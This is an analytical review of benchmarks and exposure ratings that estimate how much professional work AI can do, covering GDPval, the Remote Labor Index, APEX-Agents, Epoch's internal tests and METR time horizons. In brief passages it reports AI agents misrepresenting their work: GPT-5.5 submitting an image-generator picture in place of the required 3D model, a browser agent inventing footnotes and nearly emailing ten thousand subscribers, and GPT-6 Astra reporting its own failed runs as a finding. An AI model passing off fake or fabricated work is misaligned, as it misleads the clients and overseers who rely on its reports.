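Newer models used as raters still disagree about the overall level of exposure. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, gave nine models the same rubric and the same British job data. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The models agreed far more on how jobs ranked by exposure, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Part of the spread in shares probably comes from the cutoff, since a small shift in every score can push many jobs across 0.5 at once. Mean scores vary less but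 still substantially, from about 0.21 to 0.37 among the seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used.

The ratings also depend on the instructions, even when AI itself hasn't changed. Those seven models' scores averaged 0.47 when the prompt contained little more than the job and the task. The average fell to 0.31 when the prompt also included news and research passages and a description of working conditions, and required the models to find the step that takes most of the task's time. Pooling many raters makes the ranking more reliable, but it cannot remove an error they all share.

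### Old ratings and new models

GPT-4's 2023 ratings are partly out of date because they describe a text-only system that could take in about 2,000 words and could not run code. Of the tasks GPT-4 rated as unexposed, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga place 26.5 percent within AI's reach, including reviewing photographs of damaged property. However, their cutoff for that comparison also allows some handling of objects in controlled settings.

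Much of the rest has stayed more accurate because it never depended on how capable the model was. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga reproduced GPT-4's split between exposed and unexposed tasks with 81 percent accuracy just by checking whether a task involved the physical world. Adding their ratings of cognitive difficulty did not improve the match.

When researchers re-rate tasks with a newer model, they change the rater as well as the AI being rated. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, scores for civil service roles from older and newer versions of the same model correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, compared with 0.68 for two current models from different companies. A rise in measured exposure from one year to the next could therefore mean that AI has improved, that the newer rater gives higher scores for the same capabilities, or both. To separate these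 causes, researchers would have to keep the same rater and vary the AI it is told to consider.

### Tasks that depend on one another

All these methods score tasks separately and add up the scores. Suppose AI can do nine of an insurance claims handler's ten tasks, and the tenth is deciding whether to pay. With equal weights, the job scores 90 percent. But if the handler has to read the whole file before deciding, AI may save much less than 90 percent of the handler's time.

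Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks have to come before others, and that O*NET may leave out skills nobody thinks to write down. They conceded that their analysis would largely fail if lists of tasks do not represent how people do most of their work. Splitting tasks more finely, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga do, helps when one description combines different activities, but it can make the lists less representative of how people work. For example, they class diagnosing a heating system as purely digital, although someone usually has to stand next to it to take the readings.

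Having raters look for the slowest step partly solves the problem. In the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that does this and also adjusts the scores to records of Claude use, the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for market research analysts rises from 0.50 to 0.89. This approach still covers only the steps within a task, so it does not show whether AI could carry a piece of work from one task to the next.

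### Whether the ratings predict use

The best evidence for the ratings is that people later used AI roughly where the raters expected. Anthropic compared the 2023 scores with four rounds of data on Claude and found that 97 percent of use was for tasks rated as exposed, even though roughly 45 percent of tasks were rated as unexposed. The directly exposed tasks made up about 14 percent of the total but accounted for 68 percent of use.

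The ratings are much worse at predicting which of the exposed tasks people will use AI for. Among tasks that the 2023 study rated as exposed, Mouchel and colleagues compared those with significant recorded Claude use to those without. When one task of each kind was paired, the 2023 score was higher for the task with significant use 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. For their own seven-model scores, the figure was 64 to 67 percent. Across all tasks, the 2023 score does better, at 77 percent, but this result is inflated because Anthropic's measure of use automatically gives zero to any task that the 2023 study rated as unexposed. The 2023 ratings can therefore never be counted as missing a task that people use AI for.

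Usage records also cannot confirm the level of the ratings. Someone may consult Claude on a task and save five minutes without coming close to halving the time it takes. In computer and mathematical jobs, the 2023 ratings put 94 percent of the work within reach of language models, but Claude covered only 33 percent in Anthropic's data. Some of the gap is surely due to slow adoption, legal limits and the use of other companies' AI. For example, the ratings count authorising drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed this up, but has never seen Claude do it. Some of the gap may also be due to AI doing the work less well than the raters supposed, but usage records cannot show how much.

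## How AI does on single professional tasks

To find out how well AI does a piece of work, someone has to give the same assignment to AI and to a professional, and have a person who knows the job compare the results. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 occupations. OpenAI built it to measure what AI can do before the effects reach the economy, because new technologies often take years or decades to spread. AI now matches or beats professionals in about 85 percent of GDPval's comparisons. That figure differs from the feasible share in several ways.

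### Nine sectors and 44 occupations

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These range from real estate, at 13.8 percent, to information, at 5.4 percent, and together make up about three quarters of GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Retail has only four, so the list has 44 occupations. The people in them earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

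To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every O*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by their rated relevance, importance and frequency. None of those ratings measures the hours spent on a task, so some surprising occupations qualified, including registered nurses, recreation workers and concierges. The researchers also placed each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, which put private detectives in retail.

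Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. The people who wrote them had worked in the occupation for at least four years, and for 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. They based the tasks on work they had done. A language model screened each submission for problems, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work. People then reviewed each task an average of five times, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the materials provided.

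### A quote for medical equipment

A GDPval task consists of a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Professionals take about seven hours per task on average, but half the tasks take four hours or less.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three benchmarks for Epoch AI, summarises several of the public tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client as an Excel file. The worker gets the client's request and an Excel sheet of prices, and has to go online to find the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

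To do this well, the worker has to find the right standards, work out what they require for this order, take the correct prices from the sheet, add them up and lay out the result so a client can follow it. The AI gets one attempt and cannot ask the client questions. An expert in the occupation then sees the request, the price sheet and two unlabelled quotes, one from the AI and one from a professional, and decides which is better or calls a tie.

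The task excludes other parts of an account manager's job, such as finding the client, asking what the client really needs and perhaps negotiating the price.

### How the grading works

OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from this open set. In the 2025 tests, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

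The comparisons were not perfectly blind because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The experts also disagreed with one another fairly often. To measure this, the researchers scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two grades $H_1$ and $H_2$ as

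$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over all pairs. Experts agreed 71 percent of the time by this measure. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50 percent of the time.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also offers an automated grader based on GPT-5. Its agreement with the experts was 66 percent, not much below the experts' agreement with one another. Agreement was lower when it graded work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because language models tend to rate their own output more highly. It also cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those requiring software in a language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

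### The scores from 2025 to late 2026

In the 2025 paper, graders rated GPT-4o's deliverable better than the professional's 12.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5's 39 percent of the time. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time.

People often confuse the win rate with the rate of wins plus ties. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, calls GPT-5.2's result a 70.9 percent win rate, but Brand and Burnham's breakdown shows that about 21 points of it were ties. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some tasks may leave little room to improve on a competent professional's answer. Counting ties seems right for estimating the feasible share, since AI can meet a professional standard by matching a professional's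 work.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins plus ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | – | – | 47.6 percent | Experts |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 50 percent | 21 percent | 71 percent | Experts |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60 percent | 14 percent | 74 percent | Experts |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | – | – | 84.9 percent, probably | Probably experts |

The 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in the last row most likely includes ties, as the headline figure for GPT-5.2 does, but SiliconANGLE (2026) did not say so.

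There appear to be no published GDPval scores against professionals for the strongest models of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026) and instead reported results such as 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, but that index combines many kinds of test and does not measure how often a professional would have done better.

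The closest thing to a newer score comes from GDPval-AA, a version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the models' deliverables with one another, not with the professionals' work, and the comparisons produce Elo ratings. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported ratings from a second version: 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means it would win about 81 percent of comparisons between the two. Models have therefore kept improving on these tasks since the 84.9 percent result, but an Elo rating can't be converted into a win rate against people unless people's work is rated too.

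### Layout and file formats

In 2025, language models did worst when the deliverable was plain text, although they might be expected to do best there. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 45 percent for Excel files, 46 percent for PDFs, 48 percent for PowerPoint files and 50 percent for a mixed group of other formats. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text, but still well below its own 36 percent for Excel files and 49 percent for the mixed group.

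The Decoder suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals may have swayed the graders even when the content was no better. Some evidence supports this. Claude did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, yet Claude had the better overall score. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and look at the finished pages, its win rate rose by five points, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. But plain-text tasks come from different occupations than slide decks do, so they may be harder for AI. Clients also care about layout, so graders who prefer a well-formatted file aren't necessarily making a mistake, unless they choose a better-looking spreadsheet despite a wrong total.

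### What checking does to the savings

AI produces these deliverables very quickly. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professionals and 474 times cheaper, if nobody checks the result. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the savings when a professional has AI try the task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task themselves if it is not good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

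where $M$ is the AI's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time the professional needs without AI, and $w$ the share of AI deliverables that the professional accepts. The paper uses the win rate for $w$. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. For GPT-5, $M$ works out at under five minutes.

| AI deliverables accepted | Expected time | Change from 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 15 percent longer |
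| 39 percent (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 11 percent shorter |
| 85 percent | 174 minutes | 57 percent shorter |
| 100 percent | 114 minutes | 72 percent shorter |

The last two rows apply GPT-5's speed and the same review time to higher acceptance rates. At those values, AI has to succeed more than about 28 percent of the time to save any hours. Even if it always succeeded, more than a quarter of the hours would remain, nearly all of them spent on checking. GPT-5's cost saving was about 15 percent, similar to its time saving.

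The calculation is biased against AI in that it assumes the professional starts over after rejecting a draft and leaves out the time supervisors already spend reviewing people's work. But it also favors AI by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

To see how bad the mistakes were, the researchers had other experts review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In 23 percent of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. In about 29 percent, the expert rated the work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 percent rated catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, at most about 18 percent of all its work was unfit for use, and at most about 2 percent was catastrophic. A 2 percent rate of catastrophic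 mistakes might be tolerable for internal slide decks, but few hospitals would accept it for diagnoses.

### From a win rate to a share of work

The inference from GDPval to the feasible share goes like this:

1. GDPval's tasks represent the work of their occupations.
2. If AI's deliverable wins or ties, an employer could hand that work over to AI.
3. Therefore, the percentage of wins and ties is the feasible share.

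The first premise has some support. Experts rated the tasks about 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness, and a nurse, a lawyer and a factory engineer were among those who described them as true to their jobs. But realistic tasks can still be a poor sample of a job. For example, a collection of every letter a lawyer writes in a week would leave out the phone calls.

GDPval deliberately excludes physical tasks and those that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. For registered nurses, this removes most bedside work. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks listed for the occupations in GDPval, or 14 percent. The share of working hours covered could be much lower, or much higher if many of the missing tasks are rare.

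In these tasks, someone has also already done most of the thinking about what to do. Brand and Burnham found that all three benchmarks they reviewed consist of well-defined and relatively self-contained tasks. GDPval gives the worker only the relevant information, whereas an office worker has to find it among many files and applications and often has to ask colleagues what they want. Experts rated 89 percent of the requests as well specified by the standards of real work, so the instructions are not absurdly detailed, but the details help AI a lot. When the researchers shortened the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out things like where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context.

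A smaller problem is that some tasks are out of date. More than half the tasks involve research, and about 5 percent are set at a time that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come, which is easier for an AI that can look up what happened.

Even if GDPval's tasks represented their occupations, its 44 occupations would not represent all cognitive work. They include no teachers or scientists, and GDPval leaves out the thinking done in mainly physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. It also includes occupations with considerable physical work, because up to 40 percent of an occupation's weighted tasks can be non-digital.

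Another problem is that each occupation has the same number of tasks, so concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. These managers and registered nurses together receive about 27 percent of the pay in the 44 occupations but account for under 5 percent of the tasks. Results varied widely by occupation in 2025, so weighting by pay could noticeably change the overall result. Win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, which helps explain why AI scores far lower on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that are mostly long and visual.

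In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject choosing tasks by share of GDP. They expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few valuable fields, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 percent. GDPval's broader selection is clearly better for estimating the share of all work, but the gap in scores illustrates how heavily a result depends on which tasks a benchmark's makers choose.

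### Whether an employer could hand over the work

The second premise is wrong because AI can produce work that an employer would happily use and still lose the comparison, as the ratings of GPT-5's losses show, and it can win with work that an employer should not use unchecked. For example, a grader who prefers the AI's quote for medical equipment has judged it better than one other quote, but has not established that the prices are right or that the next quote will be as good.

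In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

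Partial scores can mislead because an experiment can be mostly sound and still reach a wrong conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then mistakenly reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models had not met the standard either. These models are more capable than GPT-5.5, which wins or ties on most of GDPval, so the different results must come from the tasks and the standard. Epoch's tasks require AI to gather context and use tools, and the work is graded against a fixed standard instead of one person's attempt.

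Still, 11 tasks from one research organisation are not a representative sample of cognitive work, and the figure of zero partly results from how Epoch chose them. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes AI look less useful than it is.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, also tests AI on single professional tasks against a fixed standard. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take professionals about two hours on average. In one, the AI must determine whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law. It has to find the relevant files among duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about an unrelated client, without web access. A language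 model then checks the answer against a list of required facts instead of comparing it with a professional's work, so there are no ties.

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the latest available top score, 30 percent, by February 2026. The top GDPval score was 74 percent at the time, even though GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long. The messy files may explain part of the gap. But Mercor's task writers also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. Brand and Burnham suspect the software also made the tasks harder, because it gave the AI 79 separate tools to manage when it might have done better by just writing code. The 30 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the feasible share in these professions, and probably too low for the AI of late 2026.

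### Why 50 percent does not mean half the work

Even with a perfect sample and perfect graders, a win rate would not measure the share of tasks AI can do, because it only compares one worker's output with another's. If two equally good accountants did the same 100 tasks, each would win about half the comparisons, though both might be able to do every task.

Ignoring ties, these invented AI systems show how far apart the two numbers can be:

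| AI system | Win rate | Feasible share |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the professional on every task | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Better on half the tasks, useless on the rest | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Always acceptable, but always slightly worse | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Better nine times in ten on every task, with a dangerous error the tenth time | 90 percent | 0 percent, if nobody checks |

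A win rate of 50 percent means parity on average. When models passed that mark on GDPval, they had become about as good as experienced professionals at producing a typical deliverable in the set. To estimate a feasible share, researchers would have to determine whether AI reliably produces work that meets the standard for each task. They could use the same tasks and graders, have the experts accept or reject each deliverable, and count the tasks on which the experts accept nearly all the attempts.

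Until someone does that, a modeller can use GDPval's 85 percent as an upper estimate of the feasible share for digital deliverables specified in advance and produced in one go. Some of the losing deliverables would be good enough to use, which is a reason to go higher. But hidden errors and uneven reliability are probably a bigger reason to go lower, since stronger models failed all of Epoch's tasks.

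Brand and Burnham expect that as AI improves on such benchmarks, tasks will get done faster and people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. In the invented office, the 85 percent could apply to most of the drafting and to any analysis the staff could specify in advance, but not to the coordination, which GDPval does not test.

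## How often AI completes whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can deliver everything a client asked for, which is usually more than one document. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it open files, run programs and keep working without a person. The project automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The highest rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025 and about 16 percent by July 2026, still far below the 85 percent on GDPval.

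### Where the projects came from

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and recruited 358 people with an average of 2,341 hours of paid work there. These freelancers sold the researchers samples of their past work for $41 each on average. Each sample consisted of the client's brief, the input files and the finished product, and nearly all came with the price, the hours worked, or both. The researchers also got permission to use a few dozen projects they found elsewhere on the web.

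The 240 projects that passed review cover 23 of the Upwork categories, including video, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, audio, web development and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Half the projects took a professional 11.5 hours or less, but a few much longer ones (up to 450 hours) raised the average to 28.9 hours. Prices are also uneven, with a median of $200 and an average of $633.

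The researchers excluded physical work, work for a team, and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. They also excluded search engine optimisation, because its results take months to show, and desktop software, because evaluators could not open it in a web browser. They left out content writing because they judged that AI could already do many of the projects. Excluding content writing makes AI's score lower than it would be for freelance work in general, whereas excluding tutoring and project management probably makes it higher.

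### Would a reasonable client accept it?

An evaluator sees the brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable and the AI's, and has up to 20 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The evaluator grades the AI's work as unacceptable and worse than the professional's, acceptable and as good, or acceptable and better. Three people grade each project and the majority decides. The AI's version may have small flaws if the professional's has similar ones. But there is no partial credit, so an excellent video with an unusable soundtrack fails.

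Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about 94 percent of the time if each had passed a random 3 percent of projects and failed the rest. The researchers also re-examined every success, and two of them regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. These checks are better evidence that the grading was accurate, but a sample of 50 can only rule out an error rate above 5.8 percent, which is more than twice the best agent's score of 2.5 percent.

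Every agent failed nearly every project in 2025, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents with one another. The evaluators chose the deliverable that was closer to acceptable or, if both were acceptable, the better one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, setting the professionals' score at 1,000 and treating a 400-point lead as ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The agents scored between 411 and 509, which means the best, Manus, would win about 64 percent of its comparisons with the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores show progress that the automation rate misses, but they don't measure how much work either agent could take over.

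The researchers also calculated what each agent would have earned if clients had paid the professional's price for every successful project. Manus would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. This is about half its automation rate because it mostly succeeded on cheap projects. A takeoff model that weights work by pay should use the 1.2 percent figure.

### The picture of the bathroom

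One of the ten public projects, which took a professional 22 hours, is to redesign an apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. The freelancer has to trace the plan to scale in drafting software, propose six furniture layouts, and design three versions of the bathroom with at least three realistic images of each. The client also wants a drawing that shows the builder where the toilet goes, and lighting, electrical and flooring plans for the chosen layout.

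OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but a client still would not accept the work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

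To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, which AI graders are bad at. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched the human pass rate of 3.3 percent on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress but not for estimating a share of work.

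The failures of 2025 were often cruder. In about 400 evaluations, 46 percent of the AI deliverables were poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes included separating vocals from music, making Halloween-themed advertisements and creating charts for the web.

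### From six projects to 38

The percentages on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240:

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33 percent |
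| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 38 | 15.8 percent |

Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a completion rate of 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. Both figures fit 35 successes, the first out of 218 projects and the second out of the full 240. The current rate of 15.8 percent fits 38 successes out of 240, so evaluators most likely graded the remaining 22 projects later and passed three of them.

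That 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the sampling error. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the true rate for Fable 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 21 percent. The increase since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differ by only one project.

Later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, appear to have no published scores. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, which draws on the official leaderboards, is out of date because it still describes current scores as low single-digit percentages. Fable 5's score is probably out of date too, given how fast the rate was rising before July.

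### How much of the gain came from better software

In 2025, agents using a computer through Scale AI's software had an hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 in computing. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for other models.

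The Center for AI Safety did not report how an older model does in the new setup, so the gain cannot be divided exactly between the models and the setup. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same software, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects, which is 7.5 of the 11.7 points gained since Opus 4.6. That difference comes from the model and perhaps Fable 5's larger budget. If the new software helped both models equally, it explains at most the other 4.2 points, and some of those surely came from improvements between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

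The index's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had already installed more applications and greatly extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects. Better software probably helps much more once a model is good enough to use it.

### Why the index and GDPval disagree

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval, probably counting ties, and 6.25 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Because the same model took both tests, the gap has to come from differences in the work, the setup or the grading.

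Project length cannot explain most of the gap. The average project in the index takes four times as long as the average GDPval task, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But within the index, the success rate does not fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly.

All-or-nothing grading could explain more. Suppose a project has ten parts, and AI gets each part right 85 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole project is right only 20 percent of the time, so the same ability could produce both scores. But longer projects should then fail more often, since they presumably tend to have more parts. The grading scale is not much stricter, since "at least as good as the professional's" means the same as a win or a tie.

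The main reason is probably that GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, while the index is full of video, sound and 3D models, which AI handles much less well. The agents' tools made this worse. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, the operating system the agents used, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. Some of the 2025 agents also depended on a separate video generator that garbled text.

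The choice of fields adds to the gap. Reweighting the results properly would require success rates for each field, and the leaderboard gives only one overall rate per model. The researchers excluded three writing categories. As a rough estimate, if Fable 5 could complete 85 percent of the projects in those, and every category counted equally, its overall rate would rise from 15.8 to about 24 percent, closing only about an eighth of the gap to 85 percent. Adding back customer service, recruiting and project management too would presumably lower that rate.

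### A time horizon of 27 hours

On another well-known measure, AI seems able to handle projects of this size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has people and AI attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. It estimates how an AI model's chance of success changes with the time a person needs. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

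The 27 hours is the time a person would need to do the work, not how long the AI can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and AI is typically several times faster than they are on the tasks it completes.

Fable 5 completed fewer than one in six projects in the Remote Labor Index, far fewer than its likely time horizon would suggest. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so the best models in July probably had a horizon of roughly 12 hours. The index's median project takes 11.5 hours, so a model with that horizon would be expected to complete about half the projects. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can now do about half of all 27-hour projects, or more than half of shorter ones.

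Even on suitable tasks, a horizon cannot give a share of work unless we also know how long the tasks in that work are. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

where $h$ is the horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, AI completes 96 percent of one-hour tasks and 21 percent of 100-hour tasks. Now take an office with 100 one-hour tasks and a single 100-hour project. AI can be expected to complete about 96 percent of the items on the list, but only 59 percent of the hours. Another office with the same AI and nothing but long projects would get 21 percent.

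The kind of task matters even more. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, such as clicking through a website. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes for these tasks. AI also does worse on the work in METR's newer tests that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

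A time horizon is meaningful only if work that takes people longer is also harder for AI, which is not consistently true of freelance projects. For example, AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it cannot transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. The Center for AI Safety tried fitting a horizon to these projects and found that it described the data poorly.

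### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, found the same pattern in February 2026 when he tried to get AI to do three pieces of his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and judged whether he would use the result.

The hardest task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch's model of AI automation, which has more than forty parameters. Ho guessed that this would take a person several days. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's, and some features were missing.

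For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey. Ho commented on the draft about forty times over two rounds, as a colleague might. The article improved in some ways but developed new problems, and he decided he would rather rewrite it from scratch.

The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which takes him about two hours. Claude could not copy and paste the whole text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

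Ho thought AI had an even chance of managing the website by late 2027, the chore by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. He did not expect to lose his job then, because he expected his work to shift to whatever AI still could not do. Epoch's later tests, which grew out of his, had the same result with much stronger models and more tasks. Three tasks from one job cannot support an estimate for the economy, but they show what failure looks like to the person who needs the work, which an automation rate does not measure.

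### What a failed project is worth

The strictness of the grading might make the index too low as a measure of labour saved. A freelancer could keep Fable 5's floor plan and redo only the bathroom. If failed projects still save a fraction $s$ of the work on average, the total saving is

$$0.158 + 0.842 \times s$$

before counting the time for checks. With $s$ at 25 percent the saving is 37 percent, and with $s$ at 50 percent it is 58 percent. Nobody seems to have measured $s$. Someone could do so by giving the failed deliverables to freelancers and timing how long they take to finish them.

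The value of $s$ may be small. Corrupted files save no work, and Ho wrote forty comments for his article and got a draft he did not want. Hong and colleagues found that their best models met 65 percent of the requirements on Epoch's tasks, but they warn that the models may have done less than 65 percent of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

Checking AI's work can take little time. Evaluators in 2025 took 11 minutes on average, while the average project takes 28.9 hours. If a client always let AI try first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, a success rate of 15.8 percent would save about 15 percent of the hours. A real client would need longer to check, without a professional's version for comparison. Failed attempts also cost money. If every attempt used Fable 5's full budget of $150, each success would cost about $950, more than the average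 project's price of $633. The real figure is lower because most attempts stayed under the limit. The index's measure of cost savings leaves out failed attempts.

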